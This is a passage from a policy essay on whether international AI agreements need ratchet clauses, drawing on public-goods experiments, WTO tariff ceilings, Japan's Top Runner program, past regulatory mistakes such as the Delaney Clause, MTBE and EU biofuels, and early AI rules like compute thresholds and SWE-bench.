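As Gallier and Sturm explain, the ratchet in those experiments worked within a single period. Players could revise their pledges continuously, but only the final pledge counted, and the next period started afresh. A player could raise her pledge slightly, see whether the others followed, and then raise it again. Each small increase was believable because nobody could withdraw a pledge at the last second. If the others didn't follow, she lost a little in that period and nothing afterwards.

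In the 2024 experiment's treatment with five decisions per round, players similarly added tokens to the pot in steps and could not take them back during the round, even in groups that had no ratchet between rounds. They began with 17.7 tokens on average, compared with 46.4 when players had a single decision, but then nearly doubled the total. Gallier and colleagues conclude that frequent small decisions let people build trust at low risk, which is relevant to how often an AI agreement should review its pledges.

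A ratchet therefore seems to help when it makes small steps irrevocable for a short time, and to deter people when it makes large steps irrevocable for a long time. States negotiating a round of AI pledges might benefit from a rule against withdrawing offers, but that would not imply that each state's pledge should also bind it in every later round.

### Adding a common minimum

Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022), in *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, looked for a way to keep the weak ratchet without the low initial contributions. Before each game, every player proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest of the four proposals became the group's minimum for the first period. The ratchet applied from then on.

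In theory, this should remove the fear of free riders. A player who proposes a high minimum takes no risk, because it applies to her only if everyone else proposes at least as much.

When the minimum was binding, average cooperation was 49.3%, about twice the 24.5% under the ratchet alone. It was also about 11 points higher than with no ratchet, although the evidence for that difference is weaker (*p* = 0.095). A minimum that players could ignore produced no significant improvement over the ratchet alone. Non-binding minimums seemed to work in the first game, but then some players contributed less than the group had agreed, and the others followed. By the fifth game, the average player started below the agreed minimum.

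The experiment had a total of 464 participants, but it adds less evidence for the ratchet effect itself than that number suggests. Of the 76 groups that played with no ratchet or with the ratchet alone, 57 came from Gallier and Sturm's earlier data. The 19 new groups showed a similar pattern, but the ratchet effect among them was not statistically significant.

A binding minimum is also hard to get in a treaty, because nobody can force a state to comply the way software can force a player. A binding minimum for early AI rules would protect each state from free riders. But if the minimum turned out to be mistaken, every member would have to keep it, so none could show the others what happens without it.

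### What the games leave out

The experiments don't directly test the effect of mistaken rules. In all these games, players knew that their contributions helped the group, which was true of every token in the simple version and of the first 90 in Gallier and Sturm's. They held back because they feared free riders, and none had to consider that the pot might turn out to be worthless.

A government deciding on an AI pledge may fear both that its rivals will do less and that its own rule won't work. The second fear gives it another reason to start low, so the cut could be larger than 55%. But a low start would also do less harm than it did in the games. Every token a player withheld there made the group worse off, whereas nobody loses when a government withholds a licensing duty that would have proved useless.

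The games also do not separate promising from doing. A player's minimum rises with what she contributes, whereas a state's minimum under a Paris-style agreement would rise only with what it promised.

Most experiments that separate pledges from contributions have left out the ratchet. In Barrett and Dannenberg's *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (2016), groups of five chose a target, made non-binding individual pledges and then contributed. Average contributions fell short of pledges in every version of the game. Letting players grade one another raised targets and pledges more than it raised contributions.

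*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) reports modest pledges even without a ratchet. The 371 participants played in groups of three. Production raised everyone's risk of a disaster, and players chose their own limits on it. Most joined the agreements and kept their pledges, but the pledges were too lax to reduce emissions. Fines for breaking a pledge didn't help, since players could avoid them by pledging little. So if states made weak first pledges under an AI agreement with a ratchet, the ratchet might not be the reason.

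### Tariff ceilings

Trade law makes it possible to compare what governments promise with what they do. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to raise their tariff on a given product above a maximum called the bound rate. The tariff they charge is called the applied rate. A country with a bound rate of 30% and an applied rate of 10% can triple its tariff without breaking its promise.

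A bound rate, the ceiling a government commits to for a tariff, works much like a weak ratchet. Governments have lowered many of these ceilings in successive rounds of negotiation, and a government that wants to raise one again has to negotiate and usually compensate its trading partners. Charging less than the ceiling does not lower it, so a cautious government can commit to a high ceiling and still open its market by charging a low tariff.

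Governments often commit to less than they do in practice. In 2007, the tariffs they applied were below the maximum they had committed to (the bound rate) in 54% of sectors worldwide. Similarly, a government might pledge to test only the very largest AI models but in practice test all large ones.

The gap doesn't prove that the ratchet effect caused the low promises. A government may have cut its tariffs for its own reasons after making the promise, or it may keep a high bound rate to trade away in the next round. The gap may also be a sensible part of the bargain. Economists have shown in models that governments facing unpredictable political pressure can do better by agreeing on ceilings than on exact tariffs, and that applied rates will then often be below the ceilings.

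If AI rules had a gap of this kind, a state could drop a mistaken requirement it had never pledged to keep, without using an escape valve.

### Ways to raise a ceiling

Two articles of the GATT let a country exceed a bound rate. Article XXVIII covers permanent changes. The country negotiates with the trading partners most affected, normally by offering them lower tariffs on other products. If they can't agree, it may raise the rate anyway, and those partners may withdraw concessions of equivalent value. Article XIX, the escape clause that Rosendorff and Milner discussed, lets a country temporarily suspend a concession when a surge in imports seriously injures a domestic industry or threatens to.

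Article XXVIII is better suited to correcting a mistake, because the change can last. But neither article's requirements depend on whether the original promise was a mistake. A country that wants to abandon a foolish tariff ceiling has to compensate its partners as much as one that is giving in to a lobby. That makes sense for tariffs, since the partners lose sales in either case. But other states would lose little if a country repealed an AI rule that had never reduced any risk, so it is harder to justify compensating them.

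By Rosendorff and Milner's counts, governments used Article XIX far less often than anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that foreign companies sell below their normal price. The rarity of Article XIX measures therefore doesn't show that governments found their commitments easy to keep. Similarly, if states could get the same relief by enforcing an AI agreement less, how often they used its escape valve would be a poor measure of how well the rules were working.

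### Do states with a way out promise more?

*Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (Kucik and Reinhardt, 2008) tested the claim that escape clauses lead states to make deeper commitments. It noted that scholars had often made this claim about the trade regime but had produced little evidence for it.

All WTO members have the same legal right to impose anti-dumping duties, but a government can use that right only if it has a domestic law and officials to investigate complaints. Kucik and Reinhardt compared countries that had these with countries that did not. Countries that could use the right were more likely to join the WTO, accepted lower tariff ceilings (bound rates), and applied lower tariffs.

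In the laboratory, players who could not go back contributed less at the start. The trade data show the reverse of this ratchet effect, with governments that had a way out both promising more and doing more.

Countries chose whether to have anti-dumping laws, which makes it hard to tell whether the laws led to lower tariffs. A government already planning to open its markets may have passed such a law to calm its domestic industries, in which case the plan explains both the law and the low tariffs. Countries with capable trade ministries may also be more likely both to pass these laws and to negotiate deep tariff cuts. Researchers can try to adjust for this statistically, but they need a factor that leads countries to adopt the laws and doesn't otherwise affect their tariffs, which is hard to find. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to groups at random.

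Even if the effect is real, it concerns relief from political pressure, as the escape-clause theory does. It doesn't show whether governments would promise more if they could relax a promise only by proving it mistaken, which is a harder condition to meet.

### Japanese televisions

Amano and Ohashi (2018), in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, studied companies whose products determined their own future regulation. Under Japan's Top Runner Program, the regulator looks at the most energy-efficient product of each type on the market in a base year. A few years later, every company's products of that type must be at least as efficient. (Legally the requirement applies to each company's average sales, but Amano and Ohashi found that in practice it worked as a minimum.)

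The rule gives companies a reason to delay selling their most efficient products. Suppose a manufacturer can already build a television that uses 30% less electricity than any other. If it sells that television before the regulator sets the standard, it will later have to make all its comparable televisions equally efficient, including the cheap ones. If it waits until the month after the standard is set, it can sell both the efficient television and cheaper, less efficient ones.

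The regulator set the standard for televisions around February 2009 and began enforcing it in April 2012. Amano and Ohashi had sales data on 854 models from April 2008 to March 2012, and the six manufacturers they focused on sold 97% of all units. Right after February 2009, the efficiency of the best new models jumped.

The jump appeared only among full high-definition sets. To explain this, Amano and Ohashi argue that competition can work in the opposite direction. A company that can make efficient televisions more cheaply than its rivals might want a strict standard, which would raise the rivals' costs more than its own. Companies' costs were more similar for full high-definition sets, partly because few suppliers could make the panels, so no company had much to gain from a strict standard.

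A jump in the data could have other causes, so the researchers built a statistical model of demand, costs and product launches and simulated what companies would have done under different incentives. They concluded that holding back was common and found no sign that any company wanted to push the standard up. An earlier version, *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change* (Amano, 2016), left more room for companies to push standards up when their costs differed. The finding that no company wanted a stricter standard is therefore less certain than the finding that companies held back.

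This behaviour makes the program look better than it was. *Japan's Top Runner Programme*, a favourable account, notes that companies have systematically met or exceeded their targets and that the government has never had to take enforcement action. Companies that held back their best technology while the regulator set the target would find that target easy to meet.

Holding back doesn't always reduce what a rule achieves overall. Michaelis and Ziesemer (2015) modelled two companies under a Top Runner-style rule. Both sold less efficient products before the regulator set the standard and more efficient ones afterwards, and total energy use over the two periods was the same as without the rule. Consumers still gained because the companies competed harder on price.

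Under the television rule, unlike a ratchet on national pledges, the best company set the minimum for all companies. An AI agreement could work similarly if it defined the minimum as the best current practice among developers. A developer with a better way to test its models might then keep quiet about it until the regulator had written the standard.

### Where the laboratory and the field agree

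Players and television makers both held back when a generous choice would have raised their own future minimum. The players stood to earn about ten euros and the companies had large businesses at stake, so the ratchet effect probably isn't just due to small stakes or inexperience. Tariff ceilings fit the same pattern, although they have other explanations. They also suggest that governments may hold back more in their promises than in their policies, an option neither the players nor the companies had.

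The evidence on how much a ratchet reduces cooperation overall is less consistent. The ratchet reduced it by almost half in Gallier and Sturm's experiment but made little difference in the 2024 experiment.

Applying the 55% cut to the earlier two-period example gives only a rough guide to what governments would do, because the figure comes from student volunteers. With *B* = 100 and *q* = 0.5, the plain ratchet was worth 56 and free reversal was worth 30. If the ratchet reduces the first rule to 45% of its strength, its value falls to about 25, and free reversal is better. But if governments would drop 80% of their sound rules under free reversal, free reversal is worth only 12, and the weakened ratchet is better. The example understates the ratchet's value in one respect, because it holds the rule at its initial strength, while in both experiments contributions under the ratchet rose by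 about 70% between the first round and the last.

None of the ratchet experiments gave players an escape valve, so the best evidence that a valve would raise first commitments is Kucik and Reinhardt's comparison of countries, despite its selection problem. Researchers could test the idea fairly cheaply in a laboratory. They could tell players that the pot might pay nothing, reveal after the second round whether it did, and let some groups lower their contributions only if they could show that the pot was worthless. If players in those groups contributed more at first than players under a plain ratchet, that would be direct evidence that a valve for mistaken rules also strengthens first commitments.

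## Case histories of mistaken rules that were hard to undo

Legislators have sometimes learned that their own rules were mistaken. The ratchet experiments had no equivalent, since no player ever learned that the common pot was worthless. This happened to legislators with an American ban on food additives that cause cancer in animals, an American requirement to add oxygen to petrol, and the European Union's biofuel targets. American limits on lead in petrol are a useful contrast, because officials considered relaxing a rule that turned out to be sound.

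### The Delaney Clause and saccharin

In 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which forbids any food additive that causes cancer in humans or animals. If an additive gives rats tumours, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not approve it, however little of it people eat. Congress extended the ban to food colourings in 1960.

The Delaney Clause treats every carcinogen as unsafe in any amount. This rule became harder to defend as chemists learned to detect residues of a few parts per trillion and toxicologists found that some substances cause tumours in animals only at very high doses or in ways that don't occur in people.

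In 1977, the FDA moved to ban the sweetener saccharin after Canadian studies found cancer in rats. The rats ate a diet of 5% saccharin, which opponents of the ban compared to drinking 800 cans of diet soda a day, according to American Heritage's *FDA Targets Saccharine*. FDA officials replied that the law gave them no choice. In April they offered to allow saccharin as tablets or powder but not in prepared food and drink.

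In November 1977, Congress passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act*, which barred the government from restricting saccharin for 18 months, ordered more research and required warning labels. Congress then repeatedly extended the suspension. In *Artificial Sweeteners*, Taylor (1985) still asked whether further extensions were appropriate now that regulators had approved a rival sweetener, aspartame. In 1991, the FDA withdrew its proposal to restrict saccharin. Congress repealed the warning requirements in 1996 and 2000, by which time the National Toxicology Program had taken saccharin off its list of carcinogens, according to Food Engineering's *Congress Clears Saccharin*.

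Congress blocked the saccharin ban within a year but took 23 years to remove the last of the warnings. It could act fast at first because saccharin was then the only sugar substitute on the American market and many consumers wanted to keep it. But Congress exempted only saccharin and left the clause unchanged.

### Pesticide residues

Food law treated pesticides on raw and processed food differently. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits for raw apples. But if processing the apples into applesauce made the residue more concentrated, the Delaney Clause banned any pesticide that caused cancer in animals.

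The Delaney Clause could make food less safe. New pesticides were often less dangerous than the ones they would replace and left smaller residues, but the EPA would not approve those that caused cancer in animal tests, according to *Resolving the Delaney Paradox*, a 1996 article in the magazine Resources. To cancel an older pesticide, the agency had to prove that its risk was unreasonable, which was very difficult. The clause also ignored harms other than cancer, so a pesticide that damaged nerves could stay on the market while a less dangerous one could not enter it because of a tiny cancer risk.

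In 1987 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended a single standard of "negligible risk" for all pesticide residues. The EPA adopted such a policy the next year. Environmentalists sued, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled in *Les v. Reilly* that the Delaney clause allowed no exception for negligible risk. Only Congress could change the clause, as *Two Decades of Enhancing Children's Environmental Health Protection* recounts.

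Earlier attempts to persuade Congress had failed. The Cato Institute's *Good Bye Pesticide*, written by a critic of the clause, suggests that the clause's supporters could easily discourage politicians from backing repeal. But the supporters also never agreed that the rule was mistaken. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*, they thought the public did not want carcinogenic pesticides in food, however small the risk.

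After losing in court, the EPA agreed to start phasing out some fungicides in 1996. Food processors who depended on them now needed a new law and were willing to give something up for it. The *Food Quality Protection Act* passed the House on 23 July 1996 and the Senate the next day. It moved all pesticide residues to a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm". In return, regulators had to add a tenfold safety margin for infants and children unless data showed it was unnecessary. The correction came nine years after the National Research Council's advice.

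Sources disagree about how much harm the delay did. *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, from the environmental group EWG, estimates that the clause applied to perhaps 80 of the 8,000 uses of pesticides on food. Resources reports that the EPA was about to cancel every food use of pesticides that left carcinogenic residues, including fungicides that strawberry growers relied on. The Congressional Research Service describes an EPA policy that makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. When the agency withdrew permission for a residue on processed food, it also withdrew permission for the same residue on raw food.

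The 1996 act also lets the EPA allow an existing pesticide to exceed the safe level if using it prevents a greater risk to consumers or a significant disruption of the food supply. Even then, the cancer risk may be at most ten times the safe level in any year and twice the safe level over a lifetime. *Resources* predicted that manufacturers would rarely if ever use this exception, because estimates of how much pesticide people eat are too imprecise to show that a product meets those limits.

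The Delaney Clause still applies to additives other than pesticides. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 "as a matter of law". The agency said the dye causes cancer in male rats through a hormonal mechanism that doesn't occur in humans, and that the evidence does not support claims that it endangers people. Manufacturers have until January 2027 to remove it from food.

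Congress could have amended the clause in any year, so no formal ratchet kept it in place. It lasted because Congress had written it so strictly that the agencies could not correct it themselves, and for most of the time nobody had enough reason to force a vote.

### Oxygen in petrol

In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require cleaner "reformulated" petrol in the American cities with the worst smog. From January 1995 this petrol had to contain at least 2% oxygen by weight, because extra oxygen helps fuel burn more completely. The law let refiners choose the additive, and most chose methyl tertiary butyl ether (MTBE). MTBE is 19% oxygen, so refiners who used it needed about 11% by volume to meet the requirement. In 1999, 87% of reformulated petrol contained MTBE (McCarthy and Tiemann, 2005, *MTBE in Gasoline*).

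MTBE dissolves easily in water, spreads quickly through soil, breaks down slowly and makes water taste and smell bad even at low concentrations. If an underground tank at a petrol station leaks, the MTBE can reach a well long before the rest of the petrol does.

Before the oxygen requirement existed, some people knew that MTBE could contaminate drinking water. Oil company engineers estimated in 1984 that widespread use of MTBE would triple the number of contaminated wells, and an EPA memorandum of April 1987 warned of "widespread drinking water contamination". But the problem seemed small until 1995, the year the requirement took effect. That year, MTBE turned up in the water supply of Santa Monica, California, and the city had to close wells, as U.S. *Senate Report 106-426* describes.

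Later evidence cast doubt on the benefits of oxygenates. In 1997 the refiners Tosco and Chevron asked for permission to sell petrol without them, and Chevron thought it might be possible to cut emissions just as much that way. In May 1999 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the additives probably did little to reduce ozone, the main component of smog. They did reduce carbon monoxide, and a separate panel set up by the EPA thought they also helped reduce toxic emissions, but in July 1999 it still recommended that Congress abolish the 2% requirement.

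California's governor ordered a phase-out of MTBE in March 1999 without waiting for Congress, and the state asked the EPA to waive the oxygen requirement. The Clean Air Act allowed waivers only where oxygenates would interfere with meeting an air quality standard, so water contamination did not qualify. The EPA refused the request in June 2001, after more than two years, and refused a second one in June 2005. California therefore had to replace MTBE with ethanol, the main alternative source of oxygen, whether or not it needed the oxygen.

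McCarthy and Tiemann describe two obstacles in Congress to abolishing the requirement. The first was that ethanol producers and corn growers feared losing sales. Ethanol then used nearly 13% of the American corn crop, and legislators from corn-growing states could have blocked any bill that ignored these concerns. The second was that MTBE producers and oil companies wanted protection from lawsuits over contaminated water, since they had used MTBE to meet a federal requirement. A bill with this protection passed the House in November 2003 but stalled in the Senate, largely because of that provision.

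Congress repealed the requirement in August 2005, six years after the EPA's panel recommended it. To satisfy the corn states, it also ordered refiners to use 4 billion gallons of renewable fuel in 2006, up from the 3.4 billion they had used in 2004, and 7.5 billion in 2012. Refiners then almost completely replaced MTBE with ethanol, according to EPA's *Gasoline* (2013).

Two studies by water utilities estimated the cost of treating the contaminated water at $25 billion and $33 billion. The petroleum industry's estimate was $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion, but it covered only cleanup that no company, insurer or public fund would otherwise pay for. None of these figures measures the cost of the six-year delay, because refiners had used MTBE since the late 1970s to raise octane, some contamination predated the requirement, and better tanks would have prevented much of the rest. Most of the contaminated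 supplies also contained only small amounts of MTBE.

The oxygen requirement survived because of ordinary legislative inertia and the industry that had grown up around it, again without a formal ratchet. Congress added a ratchet when it repealed the requirement, by making most refiners maintain the reductions in toxic emissions that they had achieved in 2001 and 2002. This protected the result that the old rule was meant to produce but let refiners stop adding oxygenates.

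### European biofuel targets

The European Union set its first biofuel targets in 2003, at 2% of transport fuel by 2005 and 5.75% by 2010. Crops absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, so policymakers expected fuel made from them to be better for the climate than petrol or diesel. The targets were non-binding and had no sustainability criteria.

Biofuels had reached only about 1% of the market when the EU began work on a stricter law, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The EU's role in promoting the production and the use of agrofuels*. The Centre thinks this was probably because there were no mandatory targets. In 2009 a new directive required every member state to get 10% of its transport energy from renewable sources by 2020. States could also count electric vehicles, but most of the renewable energy came from biofuels. Ireland, for example, expected electric vehicles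 to contribute only a little, according to a 2017 statement in the Oireachtas, its parliament.

By then there was evidence that the policy might not work. If a farmer who used to grow rapeseed for food sells it for fuel, people still need the food, and somebody elsewhere may clear a forest to grow it, which researchers call indirect land-use change. The carbon released can cancel the benefit of the fuel. In 2008 Timothy Searchinger and co-authors published the first attempt to quantify this effect, and found that it could make some biofuels worse than petrol.

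The 2009 directive required biofuels to emit at least 35% less greenhouse gas than fossil fuels. EU legislators included direct land-use change in this calculation but left out indirect land-use change, and told the European Commission to report on it by 2010. *Seven years' biofuels deliberations teaches us 'put quality before quantity'*, by Transport & Environment, a group that campaigned for stricter rules, says the Commission disliked its scientists' findings. These suggested that many biofuels were bad for the climate, especially biodiesel, which made up about 70% of EU biofuel consumption.

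In October 2012, the Commission proposed that crop-based fuels count for no more than 5% of transport energy, roughly the amount Europeans already used. After three more years of negotiation, the EU adopted a cap of 7% in September 2015 and gave member states until 2017 to write it into national law, according to ETIP Bioenergy's *FQD and its amendments*. The 10% target stayed, so the cap restricted how states could meet it. The cap also left room for crop-based fuels to grow, because 7% was more than states were using.

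The figures suggest that producers who had invested in response to the targets influenced the outcome. The proposed cap would have protected their existing sales, and the final cap was looser. Transport & Environment also discussed how to protect existing production under stricter rules, in *Optimising the 'grandfathering' of existing biofuels production*. But the science was also uncertain. Researchers had to estimate indirect land-use change with economic models, because nobody can observe whether European fuel demand caused a field to be cleared on another continent.

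No agreed figure exists for the harm the delay caused. The Egmont Institute (2014) lists higher food prices, land-grabbing, water pollution, loss of biodiversity, extra greenhouse gas emissions, and the cost of subsidies and tax relief.

The 2009 directive is the closest of these cases to an international AI agreement, although it lacked a no-backsliding clause. A member state convinced by the evidence could not lower its own 10% target and had to wait until the EU changed the law for everybody. The EU had also raised its demands when states missed the earlier target, as a strict ratchet would have required, although low compliance was not evidence of whether biofuels helped the climate.

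### Leaded petrol

Refiners used to add lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly, and people breathed in the lead from the exhaust. In 1973 the EPA began to limit lead in petrol. Large refineries had to cut it to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon by 1980, and small ones by 1982.

The companies that sold the lead additive attacked the science and tried to reverse the policy in 1978, 1982 and 1985, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2011), which campaigned for the limits. The Reagan administration was receptive in the early 1980s because it wanted to reduce the burden of regulation on business. The EPA proposed to allow more lead in gasoline, and nearly a hundred people testified on the proposal in April 1982 (Science News, *Close to 100 Testify on EPA Proposal to Increase Gasoline Lead*, 1982).

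In October 1982 the agency instead set a limit of 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol. The number was higher than the old limit, but the old limit was an average over all the petrol a refinery made, including unleaded. If only 40% of a refinery's petrol was leaded, the old rule let it put 1.25 grams in each leaded gallon, and that amount would have increased as drivers switched to unleaded. The new limit stayed at 1.10 whatever the refinery's mix, so total lead would fall as sales of leaded petrol fell. It was looser than the old rule only for refineries that still made mostly leaded petrol. Some small refiners challenged the limits that applied to them, and Judge Wald (1983) wrote the appeals court's opinion.

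New evidence then strengthened the case against lead. A study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in June 1983 tracked how lead in Americans' blood fell from 1976 to 1980, while refiners used less of it. In February 1985 the EPA published a full economic analysis, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985). According to a summary by the Cry Wolf Project, the analysis estimated that benefits would exceed costs by $700 million in 1985, largely through lower medical and car maintenance bills.

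A month later the EPA announced that it would cut the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.10 in January 1986. Wilson (1985), in *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action*, reports that the agency predicted this would spare 172,000 children from harm to their health in 1986 alone. The EPA did not ban lead entirely because some older engines needed a little to protect their valves. It estimated that need at 0.04 to 0.07 grams, according to the GAO, the auditing office of Congress. The EPA also asked for comments on a complete ban from 1988.

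A sound rule therefore survived heavy lobbying without a ratchet. One case is weak evidence of how often that happens, though, and the outcome might have been different if the data on the rule's benefits had arrived later. Some of the best data existed only because the rule was already in force. Refiners had been cutting lead for years, so researchers could compare falling lead in petrol with falling lead in blood. The EPA would not have had those data if it had been told in 1974 to prove the benefits or drop the rule. An escape valve with a strict test of evidence could likewise remove a sound AI rule before it has been in force long enough to produce that evidence.

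### What a ratchet would have changed

When Congress relaxed the Delaney Clause's ban on carcinogenic residues, it also added protection for children, and when it abolished the oxygen requirement, it made refiners keep their reductions in toxic emissions. A ratchet on each separate requirement, like the no-backsliding rule in US appliance efficiency law, would have forbidden both changes. A ratchet on the overall protection provided by the rules might have allowed them, though supporters of the Delaney Clause would have disputed that the new rules were as protective as the old ones.

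Either kind of ratchet would have allowed the European cap, because the cap tightened the conditions for meeting the 10% target, but neither would have allowed a cut in the target. Similarly, a government might add exceptions and conditions to a failed AI requirement for years because it could not remove the requirement.

A ratchet would have usefully blocked the proposal to allow more lead in petrol. But a ratchet that only compared the numbers might also have blocked the change from 0.5 to 1.10, even though that change closed a growing loophole.

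A replacement can also be a mistake. MTBE became common in the 1980s partly because it replaced lead in petrol. Ethanol, which later replaced MTBE, can help benzene from a petrol leak spread further through groundwater. Some chemicals that replaced ozone-depleting ones under the Montreal Protocol also caused new harms. If a ratchet applied to each replacement, it could lock in a second mistake after a government had undone the first.

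These cases also support Dickinson and Frazier's view that mistaken rules tend to last even without a ratchet. Congress took nine years to act on pesticides and six to act on oxygenates after expert bodies had recommended a change, and a ratchet could have prevented the changes altogether.

### Which cases people remember

These histories are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often early rules are mistaken. Hansen and Tickner took a more systematic approach in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency in 2013. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as unnecessary regulation of health or environmental risks. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and there was later at least "high confidence" in the evidence that the risk did not exist.

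Only four of the 88 cases qualified: saccharin, the 1976 American swine flu campaign, food irradiation and a corn disease. In about a third, the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain. In others, no government had regulated.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to an earlier version of the study. He welcomed the attempt to count but thought the study used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real.

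Even if the count is right, 5% can't be taken as the share of early rules that are mistaken, because the 88 cases came mostly from a few critics' lists and not from a sample of all rules. The definition of a false alarm also excludes some mistakes that a ratchet could lock in. Smog and climate change are real risks, so neither the oxygen requirement nor the biofuel targets would count as false alarms, although the first required an unnecessary ingredient and the second encouraged fuels that may have increased emissions.

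Cases in which a ratchet stopped a government from weakening a sound rule are even harder to count, because there may be no scandal, repeal or official inquiry for a historian to study. Lobbyists may not even ask for a change they know is illegal. The leaded petrol dispute left a record because the EPA was free to relax the limits and proposed to do so in public. A fair comparison would have to start with all the rules governments adopted in some field, with and without a ratchet, and follow each one to see whether it worked and lasted.

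## How early AI rules have fared since 2021

AI regulation is young enough for a rough version of that comparison, because most of the best-known rules date from 2021 or later. But none of them was subject to an international ratchet, and well-known rules probably attract more lobbying and revision than ordinary ones.

### Rules overtaken by general-purpose models

The European Commission's draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Software that ranked job applicants was high-risk, for example, while a spam filter was not. A general-purpose model can do both jobs and many others, so it didn't fit the scheme. EU governments noticed the gap within months, but it became urgent only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The European Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models in June 2023, and the final Act of 2024 has a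 separate chapter on these models.

China's government issued rules on "deep synthesis" on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. They covered software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. Providers had to label realistic fakes and tell users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice. These requirements suited deepfakes better than a chatbot that answers questions on any subject, and by April 2023 the regulator had drafted a second set of rules for generative AI.

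That second draft required AI output to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model can guarantee. The final version, in force since August 2023, requires effective measures to improve accuracy. Because the rule was still a draft, a ratchet would not have prevented this correction unless China had already pledged the draft internationally. That possibility is a reason for governments to consult at home before they pledge.

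The EU and China both closed the original gap by adding duties. A one-way ratchet would have allowed that, but it would also have required them to keep the older rules.

### Compute thresholds

Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. When the EU agreed on this threshold in 2023, very few models exceeded it. By June 2025 the research institute Epoch AI had counted more than 30. CCIA, a lobby group for large technology companies, complained that the Commission had missed a chance to raise the "outdated" threshold (Armangau 2025, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*).

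The threshold also misses capable models. A standard estimate of training computation is six operations for each parameter and each token, or fragment of text. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

a third of the EU's threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it built from V3 with little extra computation and which came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model on tests of mathematics and programming. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold individually, so such models don't escape entirely.

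Critics can therefore cite evidence that the threshold is too low or that it is too high. If a ratchet prevented the EU from loosening its rules, and it lowered the threshold to 3 × 10²⁴ to catch models like R1, it would have to keep regulating every harmless model of that size too. A cautious regulator might then leave the threshold where it is, even if it thought a lower one was worth trying.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order when he took office on 20 January 2025. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model to exceed 10²⁶ was probably xAI's Grok 3, released the following month, so there was almost no time to learn whether the general threshold identified dangerous models. Supporters of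 the revocation considered the order a burden on American developers, while defenders of the order thought the reporting took little effort and provided early warning.

A ratchet might not have prevented the revocation, even though it would have forbidden it. On the same day, Trump also ordered the United States to withdraw from the Paris Agreement, which has a progression norm. A president willing to do that might well leave another agreement with such a norm.

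California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that a law based on size could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill's supporters thought new dangers would most likely appear first in the most expensive models, and wanted to spare small companies from the requirements.

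A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which also sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its duties are mostly lighter, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents. A poor threshold does less harm when the duties attached to it are light, so a ratchet on SB 53 would be less risky than one on SB 1047 would have been, had it become law.

### A benchmark that lost its validity

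The usual alternative to compute thresholds is testing what a model can do, but these tests can become obsolete too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model proposes a change to the software, and automated tests check whether the change works. Developers widely quoted their models' scores, and OpenAI used the benchmark in its own assessments of how well models could work autonomously.

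In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and stopped relying on it. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

These flaws inflate a model's score when it has already seen the answers and lower it when a faulty test rejects a correct answer. If a state had pledged extra security for every model that scored above 70%, nobody could say whether that rule had been too strict or too lax, or whether a rule based on a better benchmark was "at least as strong". If the ratchet applied to each requirement separately, developers would have to keep running the discredited benchmark.

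OpenAI has an interest in which tests people use to judge its models, but Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. Dropping the benchmark is among the clearest corrections in the AI record, although no law depended on it.

### Uncertainty about biological risk

Governments and companies have treated help with biological weapons as one of the main dangers of advanced AI. The 2023 US order, for example, set a low threshold for biological models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) tested part of the assumption behind such rules. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone.

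Only four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates nearly equal. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

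The trial's result is compatible with both no help and substantial help from the models. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and it provides little evidence about newer models or people who already have laboratory skills. A government that dropped its biological safeguards because of this trial would be acting on weak evidence. Under a ratchet, though, it would have to keep them even if several larger trials with current models found no effect.

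### Europe's postponed duties

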